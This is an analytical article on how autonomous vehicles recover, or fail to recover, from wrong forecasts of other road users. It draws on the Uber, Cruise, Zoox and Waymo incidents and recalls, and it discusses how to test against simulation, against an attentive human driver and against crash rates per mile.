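A vehicle can recover from a bad forecast if the predictor updates it as more evidence arrives, an emergency system brakes, or a person in the vehicle takes over. In Tempe, none of these worked in time. The system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent and that it could no longer avoid it. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could only reduce the force of a crash, so it relied on the operator, who had been looking down at her phone. The Volvo's factory-fitted collision-avoidance system was inactive because it was designed to switch off during such tests.

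The missing emergency braking could have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. This estimate assumes braking at 6 m/s² from about 40 mph over the roughly 21 m that remained, and ignores any delay before the brakes took effect.

Backup systems also help less if they depend on the predictor's forecast. If a predictor fails once in 1,000 encounters and an independent backup fails once in 100, both fail together once in 100,000. If the backup acts on the predictor's wrong forecast, both may fail nearly once in 1,000. In Cruise's 2022 crash, the emergency feature worked as designed, but it braked in response to a predicted turn that the other car never made, leaving the Cruise vehicle in that car's path.

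Hard braking has its own risks. NHTSA investigated 258 Zoox vehicles after two of them braked unexpectedly and motorcyclists hit them from behind and were injured. The agency closed the investigation in April 2025 after a software recall, according to Carrier Management. The Carrier Management article does not attribute the braking to bad forecasts, but the crashes show that a planner cannot safely brake for every uncertain forecast.

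These files cannot show how often vehicles fail to recover from a wrong forecast. A vehicle that corrects the forecast and slows down in time has no crash to report, so the files mostly contain failed recoveries. Simulated tests of a predictor alone count wrong forecasts but don't measure whether the vehicle would have recovered. A tester could measure this by running the complete driving software on the predictor's counterexamples and counting how many end in a collision or a dangerously close encounter.

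### Waymo's 2026 recalls

Waymo's 2026 recalls mostly concern failures to recognise a situation or respond to it correctly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) give the counts for flooded roads and freeway work zones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the counts for the two November recalls.

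| Recall | Vehicles | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads (May) | 3,791 | A vehicle detected flood water, slowed and drove on | Limits on where and when vehicles drive, with a final remedy still in development at filing |
| Freeway work zones (June) | 3,871 | Vehicles entered work zones in 13 events | Software update, complete by 29 June |
| Closed freeway lanes (November) | 4,488 | Vehicles entered closed lanes in 11 events | No freeway trips, with a final remedy still in development on 30 November |
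| Officers' hand signals (November) | 4,488 | A vehicle set off without an officer's permission and hit another vehicle | Software update, complete by 6 November |

A perfect forecast of other road users would not have prevented the flood incident, because the vehicle detected the water and still drove on. In six of the work-zone events, vehicles in Phoenix passed ramp closure signs without recognising them. In the other seven, vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes these to the vehicles failing to recognise the work zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A forecast of another vehicle's movement may have contributed to that priority, but Waymo does not say what the hazards were.

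The hand-signal crash happened on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). The vehicle stopped as instructed, but crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. When the intersection appeared clear, the vehicle moved off and hit another that came out from behind a large obstruction. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, explains that the software did not fully retain the officer's order while the officer was out of view.

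A test of the predictor could have covered part of this crash by checking whether the forecast allowed for a vehicle hidden behind the obstruction. But the Waymo vehicle should not have moved off even if the intersection had been empty.

A similar fault had appeared at school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes vehicles that stopped, or were stopping, for a bus but set off before it had switched off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm. NHTSA opened a new inquiry into nearly 3,000 vehicles in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

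On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways. The DMV cited two incidents, according to Kelety's (2026) *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 5 November, three vehicles drove into a construction zone, and the next day a vehicle tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. The DMV will lift the restriction only when Waymo demonstrates effective corrections. These include corrections to how the vehicles detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

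Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that freeway testing continued with trained specialists behind the wheel and that service on ordinary streets was unaffected. Rivers reports that, as of 30 November, Waymo still had no final remedy for closed lanes.

### The police traffic break

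The incident on 6 November could count as a prediction failure. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes a traffic break as one or more patrol cars turning on their lights and weaving slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind. Rivers reports that the Waymo vehicle tried to get past and drove briefly onto the shoulder. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

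A predictor might forecast an ordinary lane change when a patrol car is weaving across the road. At a sideways speed of 2 m/s, the patrol car takes about 5.5 seconds to cross a four-lane carriageway. One second of history might contain only steady movement to the left, leading the predictor to forecast an open lane on the right, but that lane closes when the patrol car turns back.

The officer's swerve was probably also a response to the Waymo vehicle, which makes the scenario interactive. To foresee the swerve, the software would have to predict what the officer would do if the Waymo vehicle tried to pass. A forecast leaves out this response if it assumes the patrol car will keep weaving regardless.

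But even a vehicle with a perfect forecast could behave wrongly. If its software treats the patrol car as a slow obstacle, an accurate forecast only helps it find the next gap. The use of the shoulder suggests this kind of failure, because a driver who understood the traffic break would have stayed behind the patrol car even with a gap available.

A closed-loop test could distinguish between the explanations. The tester would give the planner correct forecasts, including how the officer would respond to each possible manoeuvre, and see whether the ego vehicle still tried to pass. Replaying the patrol car's recorded path would not be enough, because that path would not change in response to the ego vehicle.

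SIREN-Bench does not cover traffic breaks, although all its scenarios contain emergency vehicles. In its siren templates, other drivers make way for an emergency vehicle, whereas a traffic break requires them to stay behind one. A predictor could therefore do well on the benchmark without any exposure to traffic breaks.

### Simulation as evidence that a fault has gone

Companies also use simulation after a crash. Zoox stopped all driverless operations after the Las Vegas collision. Two days later, it used simulation and analysis to confirm that the failure would occur only above 40 mph, and restarted driverless service in areas with lower maximum speeds. It then found the cause, tested a software update in simulation and on vehicles with human drivers, and updated every vehicle by 17 April, nine days after the crash.

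Zoox used simulation to reproduce a known real failure and vary its conditions, which is a narrower use than estimating how safe a vehicle is. The result depends on whether the simulator covered the relevant variables. If the failure also depended on something the simulator did not vary, such as the creeping car's length, it might occur at a lower speed on the road than in simulation.

Other companies have claimed that new software would have handled an old crash better. Cruise determined that its updated software would have chosen a different path and avoided the 2022 collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

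If an update fixes a known crash, that result provides less evidence about similar cases, and developers can fit an update too closely to the crash they are studying. A stronger test would also vary the speeds, positions and timing around the original crash, and include cases the developers did not see while writing the update.

Waymo's June update was meant to help its vehicles better recognize work zones and respond to emergency vehicles near them, and the company resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Eleven closed-lane events followed between 1 October and 9 November. These may have differed from the earlier events, but the update had not solved the wider problem.

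### Comparison with an attentive driver

Some crashes are unavoidable even for a good driver, so Waymo also compares its vehicles with an attentive human in the same situation. In January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports Waymo's account that the vehicle braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo claims the impact was significantly slower and less severe than it would have been with an attentive driver. NHTSA and the NTSB have opened investigations.

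Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph removes about 88% of the vehicle's kinetic energy, but the comparison with a human driver depends heavily on the assumed reaction time. If the vehicle braked steadily at 6 m/s², it needed about 4.2 m to slow that much. A driver who started braking 0.3 seconds later would have hit the child at about 13 mph. With a 0.6-second delay, the driver would have hit the child before braking.

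This comparison mainly tests how quickly a vehicle detects danger and brakes. Prediction would have mattered earlier, if the software had allowed for the possibility that someone was hidden behind the SUV and slowed down. At 12 mph, the same braking would have stopped the vehicle in 2.4 m, before it reached the child. Standard prediction scores do not measure whether a predictor anticipates hidden people, because they only score forecasts for road users included in the predictor's input.

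An attentive driver is also a harder benchmark to beat in some crashes than in others. A person who sees a patrol car weaving across the freeway with its lights on will usually stay behind it, so braking faster than a human would not be evidence of safety there. The comparison is most informative for sudden conflicts in which both drivers recognise the danger and differ mainly in how fast they respond.

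### Crash rates per mile

Crash rates measure how the whole vehicle performs in real traffic, so they do not depend on a simulator. According to Potter, Waymo claims, based on its own comparisons, that its vehicles have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human-driven vehicles across its driverless miles with riders. An independent analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Accidents involving its vehicles in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025 because the company put more cars on the road.

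Crash counts without mileage can make a company's vehicles look less safe than they are. According to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 (94%) of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November. But a company with most of the state's robotaxi traffic would have most of the crashes even if its vehicles were safer than its competitors'. The count also includes crashes that other drivers caused.

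The reliability of a comparison with human drivers also depends on whether the human figures come from similar streets, times and weather, and on whether both sets of records include minor crashes. Serious crashes are rare, so the percentage for them is less certain than the one for all injuries. A low crash rate on ordinary streets is weak evidence of a low rate on freeways, where speeds are higher and Waymo has driven for less time.

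Crash rates can also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused a crash. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven closed-lane events, so those events added nothing to its crash rate. The DMV still judged Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because construction workers and equipment were in the zones the vehicles entered.

A low crash rate limits how much harm wrong forecasts can be causing, since they cannot cause more crashes than the vehicles have in total. It does not show how many wrong forecasts the planner or the brakes compensated for, or whether they would still do so on a faster road. A model can therefore fail often in simulation even if the vehicles using it rarely crash, and the low crash rate does not show that the simulated failures were false alarms.

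Companies could help close this gap by publishing how often their vehicles' forecasts failed per million miles and how often the vehicles recovered. They would have to define a failed forecast in advance. Reporting dangerous encounters as well as crashes would show how often the vehicles recovered only at the last moment. Cruise's figure of one incident in more than 123,560 left turns has the right kind of denominator, but it includes only the forecast that ended in a crash.
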